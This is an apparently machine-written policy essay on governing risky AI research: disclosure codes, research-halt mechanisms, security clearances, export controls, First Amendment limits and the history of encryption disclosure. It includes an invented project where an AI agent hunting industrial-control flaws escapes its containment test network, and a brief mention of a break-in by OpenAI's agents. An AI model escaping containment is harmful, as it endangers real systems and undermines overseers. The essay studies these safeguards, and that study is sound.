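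The evidence that researchers need such a code is still thin. In Navaie's pilot of ten papers, none had independent verification, nine discussed their limitations, four reported worst-case tests and one met the standard for disclosure. A larger study with two coders is under way. Navaie also scored eight influential papers against the principles and wrote that independent verification came out near zero in every group. But the published averages reach 1 on a scale from 0 to 2 in two of the four groups. A score of 1 means strong internal checks but no outside one, so the audit shows partial practice more than total neglect. Nobody has yet tested whether following the code makes research more reliable, though Navaie proposes a trial.

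### Scher's checks on a research halt

Scher imagines that governments have agreed to stop research that would make frontier AI more capable, but leaves open exactly which research they would ban. Organisations with the skill to break the ban would declare themselves and accept monitoring. The catalogue's 28 mechanisms include registration of research plans and pre-publication review.

Scher would have an international authority screen research plans, mainly to catch forbidden work that researchers might otherwise begin by accident. Screening would also remove the excuse of accident, since any forbidden research that still took place would mean that either the authority had misjudged the plan or somebody had evaded the process, which is itself a flagrant violation. Pre-publication review then checks the finished work. Scher's precedents include the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which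 lets the government block publication of patent applications that affect national security. Computer scientists often develop code in public, so the authority would also have to stop that practice for high-risk work. Otherwise, the method would be public before the paper reached a reviewer.

In a rough order of priority for declared organisations, Scher ranks registration seventh of twelve mechanisms and pre-publication review eighth, well behind AI tools that inspect a laboratory's code. Neither would find a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. Registration also requires officials to predict what a line of research will lead to, which Scher calls "inherently difficult".

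The paper ends by warning that a government could use these mechanisms for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that the authority could leak what it learned. Well-meaning officials could also draw the boundaries badly and damage permitted work. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort devoted to it to 1 to 10 per cent of its former level. A halt is meant to have that effect, but a vague definition could do the same to neighbouring fields. Navaie has a milder worry, that compulsory registration might deter exploratory work.

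In practice, the two proposals differ most when nobody makes a decision. Under Navaie's code, the researcher can publish unless a committee justifies a restriction, while under Scher's scheme, the researcher has to wait until the authority clears the work. Neither proposal has projects set their own stopping conditions in advance, so a team that wants all four controls has to add the milestone gates itself.

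### An invented project, from sealed plan to publication

The following project is invented, including its people, dates and results. A university team of five wants to know whether an AI agent can find serious flaws in industrial control software, the programs that run machinery such as the pumps in a water plant. It obtains 40 programs from one manufacturer and gives the agent 24 hours with each. The main outcome is the number of programs in which the agent finds a flaw that would let an intruder take over a machine remotely. The team predicts that the agent will find such a flaw in at most four programs.

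The funder picks and pays three reviewers: an engineer from another university, a specialist from a government cybersecurity agency and a retired plant operator. The grant agreement gives them the power to stop the work at either gate.

On 1 February 2027 the team seals its plan with a hash commitment. The gate on 12 April tests containment. The agent must fail in all 20 trial runs to reach any machine outside the test network, because an escape could damage real systems. In one run it reaches a printer on the university's network. The reviewers halt the project, and the team finds a wireless adapter that somebody had left switched on. The agent passes a full repeat of the test on 3 May, after a delay of three weeks.

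The gate on 14 June falls halfway through the programs. Under the plan, the team must stop if the agent has found serious flaws in more than four of the first 20, and it has found them in seven. The reviewers let the second half go ahead on condition that the agent builds no working attacks and the team reports each new flaw to the manufacturer within a day of confirming it.

The manufacturer gets its first notice on 16 June, before the outside review of the results. Waiting until that review ended on 9 August would have delayed work on the repairs by 54 days. The notice gives the manufacturer 180 days, twice the usual limit in computer security, because many plants install updates only during planned shutdowns.

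By the time the review begins, the team claims to have found flaws in 13 of the 40 programs. The reviewers read the logs for all 13 and rerun the agent on five programs chosen at random. They reject one flaw because an intruder would need a physical key to exploit it, and the registered definition excludes such flaws. That leaves 12 of 40, or 30 per cent, which is three times the team's highest prediction. Because the plan is sealed, the team cannot later claim to have expected this result.

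| Date and step | What the team knows | What the reviewers know | What the public knows | If the reviewers object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February: sealed plan | The plan and prediction | The same | The general question, the hash and its date | The team revises the plan and seals it again; the old seal stays on the public list |
| 12 April: containment gate | How the trial runs went | The same, from the original logs | Nothing new | Work stops until the agent passes a repeat test |
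| 14 June: halfway gate | Flaws in 7 of 20 programs | The same | Nothing new | They end the project or set conditions |
| 16 June: notice to the manufacturer | Every flaw so far | The same, and the text of the notice | Nothing new | They can correct the notice but can't block it |
| 12 July to 9 August: outside review | Claimed flaws in 13 of 40 programs | The same, with the plan and all logs | Nothing new | The team corrects the result or must publish the disagreement |
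| 16 August: public notice | The corrected result, 12 of 40 | The same | An agent has found serious flaws in some industrial control software; details are due on 13 December | They can change the wording or delay the notice by up to 14 days |
| 13 December: full publication | Everything | Everything | The paper, the plan and every departure from it | They can withhold the method until a new date, with public reasons; the team can appeal |

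The August notice doesn't name the manufacturer, which warns its customers privately. On 13 December the team also reveals the random value that opens the seal, so anyone can check the plan. It still withholds the logs that would help someone attack an unrepaired plant. In Navaie's terms these logs stay at level 2, where vetted researchers can use them to repeat the work. The committee will reconsider that restriction in June 2028.

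The paper can claim that this agent found serious flaws in about a third of one company's programs. It can't give a rate for industrial software in general, because the other manufacturers' programs might be much better or worse.

### Paperwork, waiting and secure rooms

By December the team has written a plan, two gate reports, a hazard assessment, a public log entry, notices to the manufacturer and a list of every departure from the plan. A large company can give much of this work to specialists, but in a team of five the researchers have to do it themselves, which takes time away from running the experiment.

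The project takes 315 days from seal to paper, and would take much longer with slower reviewers. The US biology board's normal limit for a review is 90 days. If the invented team had to wait that long for each of its four reviews (the plan, the two gates and the results), the waiting alone would take 360 days. Scher expects automated screening to be much faster than ethics boards or drug regulators. Screening might work for sorting routine plans, but a program would have had trouble spotting that one of the 13 flaws needed a physical key.

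The team also needs a locked room, computers with no outside connection and somewhere to leave phones. The strictest measures in Scher's catalogue, meant for a halt on frontier research, include government-approved rooms for secret material and monitoring software on every work device. Isolating the computers makes leaks less likely, but it also limits which models the team can use. The leading AI models run on their developers' servers, which an isolated computer can't reach. The team would have to use a model it can download, or persuade a developer to install one in the room. Results from a weaker model could make the danger look smaller than it is.

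### Clearance times

The invented project isn't classified, so its members don't automatically need security clearances. They would need clearances if the government specialist wanted to share classified intelligence, such as which plants foreign hackers had already entered.

That could take up most of the project. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports that a US contractor now waits 243 days on average for an initial Top Secret clearance, including 97 days for the investigation and 126 for the decision. In Australia, AGSVA (2026), the government's vetting agency, gives a median of 184 working days for the highest level and 84 for priority cases. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024) gives the British target for the top level, and Jarvis (2025), in *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, told Parliament that the vetting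 service was meeting all its targets.

| Clearance | Time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| US contractor, Top Secret | 243 days | Average for all cases, start to decision |
| US contractor, Secret | 197 days | Average for all cases, start to decision |
| UK, Developed Vetting | 95 days | Target for 85 per cent of cases |
| Australia, Positive Vetting | 184 working days | Median over the past year |
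| Australia, Negative Vetting 1 | 70 working days | Median over the past year |

These figures aren't directly comparable, and official US reports can make the wait look much shorter. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, but that covers only the investigation and only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. Pending cases have risen from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that more than 60 per cent of the clearance data it reviewed was unreliable, and much of what agencies reported for 2020 to 2024 understated the time taken.

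AI may speed up background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass them up to a person. The whole process still takes months on average.

If a member of the invented team applied for a Top Secret clearance on 1 February and waited the average time, the decision would come on 2 October, more than three months after the halfway gate. It makes more sense to choose a reviewer who already has a clearance and can tell the team what to change without saying why. The team would have to take that advice on trust, but its members would avoid the lifelong duty to submit their writing for review that can come with a clearance.

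### Foreign colleagues

Suppose one of the team's doctoral students is a Chinese citizen. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If the team withholds its results, it may lose the exemption for openly published research, and the student could then need a licence to read a colleague's logs.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains how slow and uncertain licensing can be. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. US policy is to refuse all licences that would give Chinese citizens access to technical data on weapons. The rules can also change suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company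 had no way to screen users by nationality, so it cut off access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

Excluding foreigners would remove many of the best people for this work. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. The export rules would affect fewer people than that, since the estimate includes some who are now citizens or permanent residents, but the number is probably still large. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that exclusion by nationality also drives talent elsewhere and encourages China to build its own capacity.

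Just Security instead proposes vetting people according to the harm their access could cause. Most staff would face only a check of immigration status and government watch lists. People who test models for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about foreign travel, contacts and money, and the few who could copy a model or switch off its safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. In the invented project, the student could analyse the anonymised scores after a light check but would need a deeper one to read the attack logs. This is fairer than a ban, although a student with family in China may have more contacts to explain than an equally trustworthy colleague without family there.

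Vetting also takes staff. The Pentagon had two people to check 27,000 research awards for ties to adversaries (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*). It now plans to screen academics with AI. Under its rules, writing a paper with a scientist based in China isn't enough to lose funding, but a program that misreads an old partnership could still flag someone wrongly. Some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, under which US prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges.

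Other parts of the government are pursuing conflicting aims. *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Transportation Department has started using AI to look for grant applicants' foreign ties. Two months earlier, the White House had published a science strategy that favours attracting and keeping foreign talent in fields important to national security (Graham, 2026, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*). A foreign student choosing a thesis topic in 2026 could reasonably decide to avoid sensitive work.

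### Late theses and lost credit

Another student on the invented team must submit a thesis by 30 September, about ten weeks before the team can publish. The university could let the examiners read the main chapter in confidence and keep the library copy closed until 13 December. The student would get the degree on time but apply for jobs that autumn with little to show except a public notice of a few sentences. A supervisor can reduce the risk by making sure at least one chapter contains nothing sensitive, though this is harder to arrange once the project has begun.

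A rival may also publish first. At an average of two rediscoveries a year, there is about a 63 per cent chance that someone else will find the result during the 180-day hold. The chance of losing credit is lower, because not everyone who finds the result would publish it. But the researchers most likely to publish early are the ones who feel least bound to wait for a repair, and they gain from doing so under the usual rules of scientific credit.

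### Remedies and their limits

**Time limits on reviewers.** The invented funder gives its reviewers five working days at each gate and 28 days for the results. It must also decide what happens when a reviewer misses a deadline. If it counts a missed deadline as approval, overworked reviewers will let dangerous projects through, and if it counts one as refusal, they will block harmless ones. The funder can avoid both problems by passing the decision to named substitutes, if it can find them. It also needs enough reviewers to meet the deadlines. The Pentagon's two checkers would each have had to check about 54 awards every working day to get through 27,000 in a year.

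**Dated proof of priority.** On 9 August the team can seal its reviewed result as well as its plan. If a rival publishes in October, the team can show the sealed result to a journal editor in confidence, and the journal can print both papers with both dates. The reviewers' confirmation rules out the possibility that the team sealed several guesses and revealed only the one that turned out to be right. But the seal proves only that the team knew the result, and other scientists may feel that the rival deserves more of the credit for telling them about it.

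**Funded compliance staff.** A university could employ someone to run the secure room, keep the logs and prepare the forms for several projects at once. Navaie warns that without such help, the code could favour rich institutions that already have the staff and computing power. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety-research budgets for teams that try to refute important claims, and also pay for shared testing systems. That money would support outside review but not the paperwork. A laboratory that adopts the code alone also takes on burdens that its competitors avoid, so Navaie wants conferences and funders to require it of everyone.

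**Appeal.** If the reviewers insist on withholding the method after 13 December, the invented team can ask for a new panel. The method stays secret while the panel decides, so even a successful appeal delays its release. An outsider who appeals is worse off than the team, because they must argue that the secrecy is unjustified without seeing the material. Researchers would need an appeal most under a system like the one in Scher's catalogue, where an authority could stop a project before it began. The catalogue suggests that an international judge could approve search warrants, but it offers no similar protection to researchers whose plans the authority rejects.

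## When a government may lawfully restrict research

US policy on open research still rests on National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. Agencies must leave such work unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research at a university or laboratory, the agency has to classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the money.

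The directive followed a dispute over Soviet efforts to acquire American technology. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson of Cornell University found that open scientific communication posed little near-term military danger compared with other leaks. The panel thought a small "gray area" of university research needed limits short of classification. Reagan's directive made no special provision for this research, but it allowed restrictions that Congress had put into law.

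No president is known to have revoked the directive, and JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), written for the National Science Foundation (NSF), concluded that its principles remained valid. But the directive is presidential policy rather than law, so a later president could revoke it without Congress's approval. It also covers only federally funded work, so it has never protected research that OpenAI or Anthropic funds with its own money.

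### Controls on unclassified research

Agencies have since found ways to control research without classifying it. In 2010 President Obama created a single system for "controlled unclassified information" to replace the differing labels agencies had used. His order didn't mention research security, but agencies later began using the system to help carry out a 2021 presidential memorandum on research security and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

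These controls weaken the directive by taking research outside its definition of fundamental research. Suppose an agency classifies nothing but offers a grant on condition that it approves every paper. If the university accepts, the researchers are no longer free to publish, so the work stops counting as fundamental research and loses its exclusion from export controls.

JASON called the system a "rather blunt and ineffective tool" for protecting research. Anyone who holds the information must use computers that meet 110 security provisions, and some universities have said they will refuse grants with such terms. The group advised NSF to judge individual projects instead of whole fields. For most sensitive projects, it preferred training researchers, improving computer security or changing the project's scope, none of which would affect the right to publish. It would reserve mandatory approval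 of papers for a small number of highly sensitive projects, and noted that NSF could also decline to fund them.

JASON argues for leaving early research open partly because a foreign government that reads about a new idea must usually invest heavily before it has a working technology, and the idea may change along the way. The investment needed is smaller for some AI research, where a small team can test a published method on a few chips. It is still large for methods that are useful only in very large training runs.

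The government's more recent measures mostly concern partners and funding. In January 2026 the Pentagon barred fundamental research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies (Department of War, *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*). In July NSF replaced case-by-case approval with a full ban on working with restricted institutions and their employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). The Pentagon also told 30 universities to investigate their ties with China, Russia and Iran by 31 August or risk losing federal funding (AIP, 2026, *The Week of Aug 24, 2026*). By October universities were cutting foreign ties to comply (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). Researchers who follow these rules can still publish freely,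 but they may have fewer people to work with.

### The legal tools

The government has five main ways to restrict research, and each leaves a large gap.

| Tool | What triggers it | Whom it binds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | An official decides that releasing information which the government owns, commissions or controls could damage national security | Government staff, contractors and others with authorised access | Work that a company funds itself and keeps out of government hands |
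| Atomic Energy Act | The subject: nuclear weapons design, or making and using the material for bombs and reactors | Anyone, including private researchers | AI methods in general |
| Invention Secrecy Act | A patent application that an agency considers dangerous to publish | The inventor and others with notice of the order | A discovery that nobody tries to patent |
| Export controls | Sending controlled technology abroad or releasing it to a foreigner in the United States | Companies, universities and individuals | Published information, and research that the team is free to publish |
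| Contract terms | A signature | Whoever signed | Everybody else |

Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. Officials also cannot classify a private laboratory's paper just because its contents alarm them.

The Atomic Energy Act goes further because information within its scope is secret from the moment somebody creates it, or "born secret", as lawyers call it. If a private team's AI model worked out a new way to build a hydrogen bomb, the result would be secret even if no official had seen it. Congress has not passed an equivalent law for dangerous AI research.

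Under the Invention Secrecy Act, a secrecy order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. An inventor who violates the order can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors who comply can claim compensation for losses from the order. The Act would do little to stop an AI researcher who wants to publish a method without seeking a patent.

Delayed disclosure and confidential outside review make research safer, but they can also bring it under export rules, which gives careful researchers an incentive to avoid them. A team can normally put its results online for everyone, including hostile governments, without a licence. But it may need one to show results to a single foreign reviewer while a sponsor has the power to withhold them. Once the sponsor no longer has that power, the results are again excluded from the rules.

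The team would need a licence only if the technology were on a control list or otherwise restricted. The rules on hacking tools also exempt some information that people share to report a flaw, which would help the team send details to a foreign software maker.

### The constitutional argument

None of the tools gives officials a general power to stop a private researcher from publishing. If they asked a court for an order, the researcher would probably make this argument:

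1. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, covers research papers.
2. An order not to publish is a prior restraint, because it stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.
3. Courts allow a prior restraint only if the government proves that publication would cause grave and immediate harm.
4. The government can't prove that about this paper.

Few lawyers would dispute that a written paper is protected speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. They want to find restrictions on dangerous AI that would survive in court, so they have little reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

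Whether a government may restrict code is less certain, because code can run on a machine as well as show people how something works. Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a graduate student. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, he challenged export rules that required a licence to publish online its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. In 1999 two of three appeals judges ruled for him. They found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadlines and lacked proper court review.

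The ruling has little force as precedent. The court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The judges had also stressed that they were not protecting all software, and they did not decide whether object code, the version a computer runs, was protected. Mark and Scher compare a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to object code, and doubt that courts would protect weights as speech. Other courts have since held that code can be speech, but have given the government more room to regulate what code does. The government would therefore have a better chance of blocking the release of a dangerous model than of blocking a paper about it.

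The second step depends on how the government acts. Labelling a study "classified" doesn't stop a newspaper that already has it from publishing it, as Mark and Scher point out, so officials have to ask a judge for an order. Refusing to fund a project isn't a prior restraint either, but requiring every researcher to get permission before publishing would be, even if officials approved most papers. In cases about film censorship and other licensing, courts have required clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge and a rule that the censor must justify a refusal. An American version of the pre-publication review in Scher's catalogue would need at least those safeguards, and judges might still strike it down if they treated it as an outright ban on certain research.

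The leading case on the third step is *New York Times v. United States* (1971). The government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost six to three. In its short joint opinion, the court said only that the government had a "heavy burden". Lawyers often quote stricter wording from Justice Stewart's separate opinion, that publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" before the government can block it. Mark and Scher treat this as the test, but a court could adopt a somewhat looser one.

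### The hydrogen bomb article

The US government has at least once won a court order blocking publication of a technical article. In March 1979, Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, stopped *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing Howard Morland's account of how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the account together from public sources and interviews. Warren doubted that readers could build a bomb from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He sided with the government because he thought the possibility of nuclear war outweighed the harm of delaying publication.

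*United States v. The Progressive* is a weak precedent for AI. Warren was a trial judge, and no higher court ruled on whether he was right. His order kept the article out of print for about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, so the government dropped the case and the magazine published the article. Unlike a judge in an AI case, Warren could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which allows the government to seek such orders, and on the known effects of hydrogen bombs.

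An AI researcher would therefore often succeed at the fourth step. Suppose a team wants to publish a way of training agents to break into water plants. The government would have to show that attackers would use the paper before operators could protect the plants, and that nobody could undo the damage. It would have a stronger case against a tested recipe for a pandemic virus, because nobody could recall the virus once it was released. In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought that nobody had yet demonstrated AI causing destruction that would satisfy the test. The break-in by OpenAI's agents the following July is better evidence that models can do harm, but we can infer little from it about the effects of publishing a particular paper.

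In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher argue that courts might accept similar reasoning for rules on releasing models that could help people make biological weapons. That reasoning is harder to apply to a scientist who publishes a paper for everyone, because the judges stressed that the law covered work done with or for the groups and left people free to speak independently.

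### When researchers have agreed to review

The government's legal position is much stronger if the researcher has already agreed to the restriction. When Frank Snepp joined the CIA, he promised to get its approval before publishing anything about the agency, but he later published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still let the government take all his profits from the book and require him to submit future writing about the agency for review.

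The majority in Snepp v. United States treated the agreement as a reasonable way to protect secrets, so the government did not have to prove that the book would cause immediate harm. Snepp had accepted a position of trust and broken its terms. Three justices dissented, and the court decided the case without oral argument, but the ruling still stands.

In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five former officials challenged the modern review systems at the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence over their vague standards and long delays. A federal appeals court relied on *Snepp* to uphold the systems, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. An AI expert who accepts access to secret intelligence for one review may therefore have to submit related writing for the rest of their life.

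There are limits on the publication restrictions that the government can attach to research funding. In 1991 a federal judge in Washington ruled for Stanford University after health officials demanded a contract clause letting them block early publication of results from artificial heart research. The judge found that the clause violated the First Amendment, even though Stanford could have turned down the money. This ruling is a better comparison for most university AI projects than the CIA cases, because the research was unclassified and the researchers had no access to state secrets. However, it is only a trial court's decision, and a judge might be more willing to allow restrictions on a project with an obvious security risk.

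The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. Anthropic could redact METR's report because METR had agreed to terms that allowed it. If government officials ordered Anthropic to demand those redactions, METR would have a much stronger free-speech claim.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department used export law to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence from that moment, without a public rule or a chance to comment. Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. The letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it four days later.

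Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation on exports that might serve military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia. The second is a part of the Export Control Reform Act that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation fits the order badly because the order covered foreigners from every country, except lawful US residents, and did not explain how the models would be used for military intelligence.

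A more basic problem is that a person who types a question into Fable receives an answer but not the model. Commerce officials have previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and they said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as a release of it. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House passed a bill in January to cover foreign remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

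Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy many of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is unconvincing, because engineers can also laboriously work out source code from object code, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce might have a better argument about particular answers if they contained information needed to develop or use a controlled hacking tool. That argument would support filtering dangerous answers better than it would support cutting off every foreigner.

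One user of the service sued on 23 June. Commerce then exempted selected organisations and their foreign employees from the Mythos restriction, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes. On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models. That probably left a judge with little to decide, so the department's reading of the law remains doubtful, but the department could rely on it again in another letter.

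The order restricted access to two finished models but did not forbid publishing research, so a scientist could still have written about earlier experiments with them. In practice it interrupted research, because outside scientists could no longer run the models and Anthropic had to bar its own foreign staff from them. Commerce's legal case is strongest for employees who can handle the weights, because giving them the weights actually transfers the technology. A future order limited to weights could therefore stop a foreign researcher from examining how a model works without affecting ordinary customers.

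### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's dual-use export regulation also exempts information in the public domain and "basic scientific research". Research qualifies as basic only if its main purpose is to gain knowledge of fundamental principles rather than to reach a practical goal. The American exclusion includes applied research and depends instead on whether the team is free to publish.

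A European team studying why neural networks learn could keep its results private and still use the EU's export-control exemption for basic scientific research. A team building an agent to find flaws in control software has a practical aim, so it could need a licence to send unpublished controlled technology outside the EU, even if it planned to publish everything a month later. The EU has no general rule that treats showing technology to a foreign colleague inside its borders as an export.

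The United Kingdom applies similar export exemptions but checks many foreign researchers before they arrive. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, the Foreign Office vets people who want to do postgraduate study or research in subjects with possible military uses, including some areas of computing and engineering. Citizens of EU countries, the United States and several other allies are exempt. Anyone else who needs clearance must get a certificate before applying for a visa. The government can therefore keep a person out of a laboratory without reviewing a paper, but vetting a researcher does not reveal what the project will discover.

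## Encryption research from 1977 to 2026

US officials have argued with academics about encryption research since the 1970s, and AI revived the argument in 2026. Code-breaking is the hardest test of the four controls because a proof that a cipher is weak gives its users a reason to replace it but also gives attackers a starting point for breaking it.

A standard cipher, unlike most software, has no single maker who can repair it after a private warning. Banks, hospitals, phone makers and armies run their own copies, so a warning that reaches everyone who needs it is nearly public. Replacing the cipher can take years, and doing so does not protect messages that a spy has already recorded.

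Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, expresses the timing problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that messages must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the cipher, and z the years until an attacker can break it. Some messages will be exposed if

x + y > z.

Suppose messages must stay secret for 10 years (x), replacing the cipher takes 3 years (y), and attackers will be able to break it in 8 years (z). A message sent in year 3, just before the switch, should stay secret until year 13, but an attacker can read it from year 8. Withholding the method of attack may increase z. A public warning reduces y, because people replace the cipher sooner, but it may also reduce z, because attackers learn that there is a method to find.

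Secrecy also makes it harder to judge whether a cipher is safe. People trust a cipher because experts have tried and failed to break it, but a lack of published attacks is weaker evidence of safety if successful attacks stay secret.

### The letter and the secrecy order

Until the mid-1970s, governments did most serious work on codes in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and other academics soon took up the subject.

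On 7 July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, in a letter that members who published or presented work on cryptography could break US arms export rules, which covered technical information about encryption as well as equipment. Meyer wrote as a private member and did not mention that he worked for the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative.

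The letter still changed what researchers did. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology stopped mailing a paper on RSA, a new encryption method, while it took legal advice. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' work himself, because Stanford's lawyers were less sure they could protect a student from prosecution. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop private researchers from sharing ideas about cryptography. But the government kept the rules and was defending a version of them against Bernstein two decades later.

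George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented an encryption device with a student, and they applied for a patent. In April 1978, the government used the Invention Secrecy Act to order him not to discuss the device. His chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and officials lifted the order that June.

### The voluntary review plan of 1981

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wanted his agency to see papers before publication. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for an arrangement that both sides could accept. Its members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's own general counsel. In February 1981 the group proposed voluntary pre-publication review:

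1. The NSA tells researchers which subjects concern it.
2. Authors who are willing send the agency their manuscripts.
3. The agency replies promptly and explains any change it wants.
4. An author who disagrees can go to a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two members, and the president's science adviser appoints three from names put forward by the National Academy of Sciences.
5. The author decides whether to publish, whatever the agency or the committee advises.

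Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that businesses and private citizens needed good encryption, and that public ciphers would be worse if researchers avoided the subject or kept quiet about weaknesses. He also argued that review could spread from cryptography to the many areas of mathematics and computer science that overlap with it, and that foreign researchers would publish in any case. He thought the NSA should protect its advantage by staying ahead of everyone else.

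The plan did not provide for a public list of submissions, so outsiders had to rely on the NSA for any count of the papers it received or asked authors to change. By most accounts the agency seldom asked for changes. Even a reliable count would be weak evidence of how well the review caught dangerous papers, because an author who expected an objection could choose not to submit.

Researchers gradually stopped submitting papers for review because there was no reward for doing so and no penalty for skipping it. The field was also growing quickly and holding its own conferences in Europe as well as the United States. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner for open cryptography, obtained a copy and posted it online.

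### The export fight of the 1990s

In the 1990s the government concentrated on encryption products, and for much of the decade companies could freely export only software with short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, found one by trying possible values on borrowed computers for eight days. American firms complained that foreign customers could buy stronger products elsewhere. The government relaxed most of the limits in 2000, but some software kept the weak "export-grade" settings. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force many websites to use them.

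The Clinton administration also proposed the Clipper Chip, a device that would encrypt messages while the government held spare keys. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it and that the administration eventually dropped it. If the government had let only cleared reviewers study the chip, the public might have learned of the flaw much later.

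### Three disclosures in 2026

AI changed the dispute by making new attacks much cheaper to find. On 28 July Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had discovered. One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed way of signing messages so that recipients can tell who sent them. HAWK was a candidate in a US government competition for methods that would withstand quantum computers. A powerful enough quantum computer, if anyone built one, could break most of today's signature schemes.

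Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos took about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, to improve on the best attack on HAWK that experts had found in two years. For the smallest version of HAWK, the work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the lost strength but remove much of HAWK's appeal, which was its efficiency.

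The other attack was on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that protects most stored data and web traffic. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works on seven. It is 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best, but the victim must encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, which would take about 1.3 quadrillion years at a billion messages a second.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies to the US government and companies, and asked academics whether the results were correct. It then published both papers in full, with working code for the HAWK attack. Mythos took a week to find the AES attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. The company held back the details of several newer attacks on other shortened ciphers until it understood them better.

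Publishing in full was an easy choice in July because nobody used HAWK or seven-round AES to protect anything. Anthropic wrote at the time that researchers should work out what to do if a model broke a system that people relied on.

In November, Anthropic had results closer to real use. They concerned lattice problems, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, which are planned to replace today's vulnerable methods. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how Anthropic first shared the findings privately with several cryptographers. When the company published them on 30 November, outside experts calling themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group released their own assessment, which found no practical break in any standard in use.

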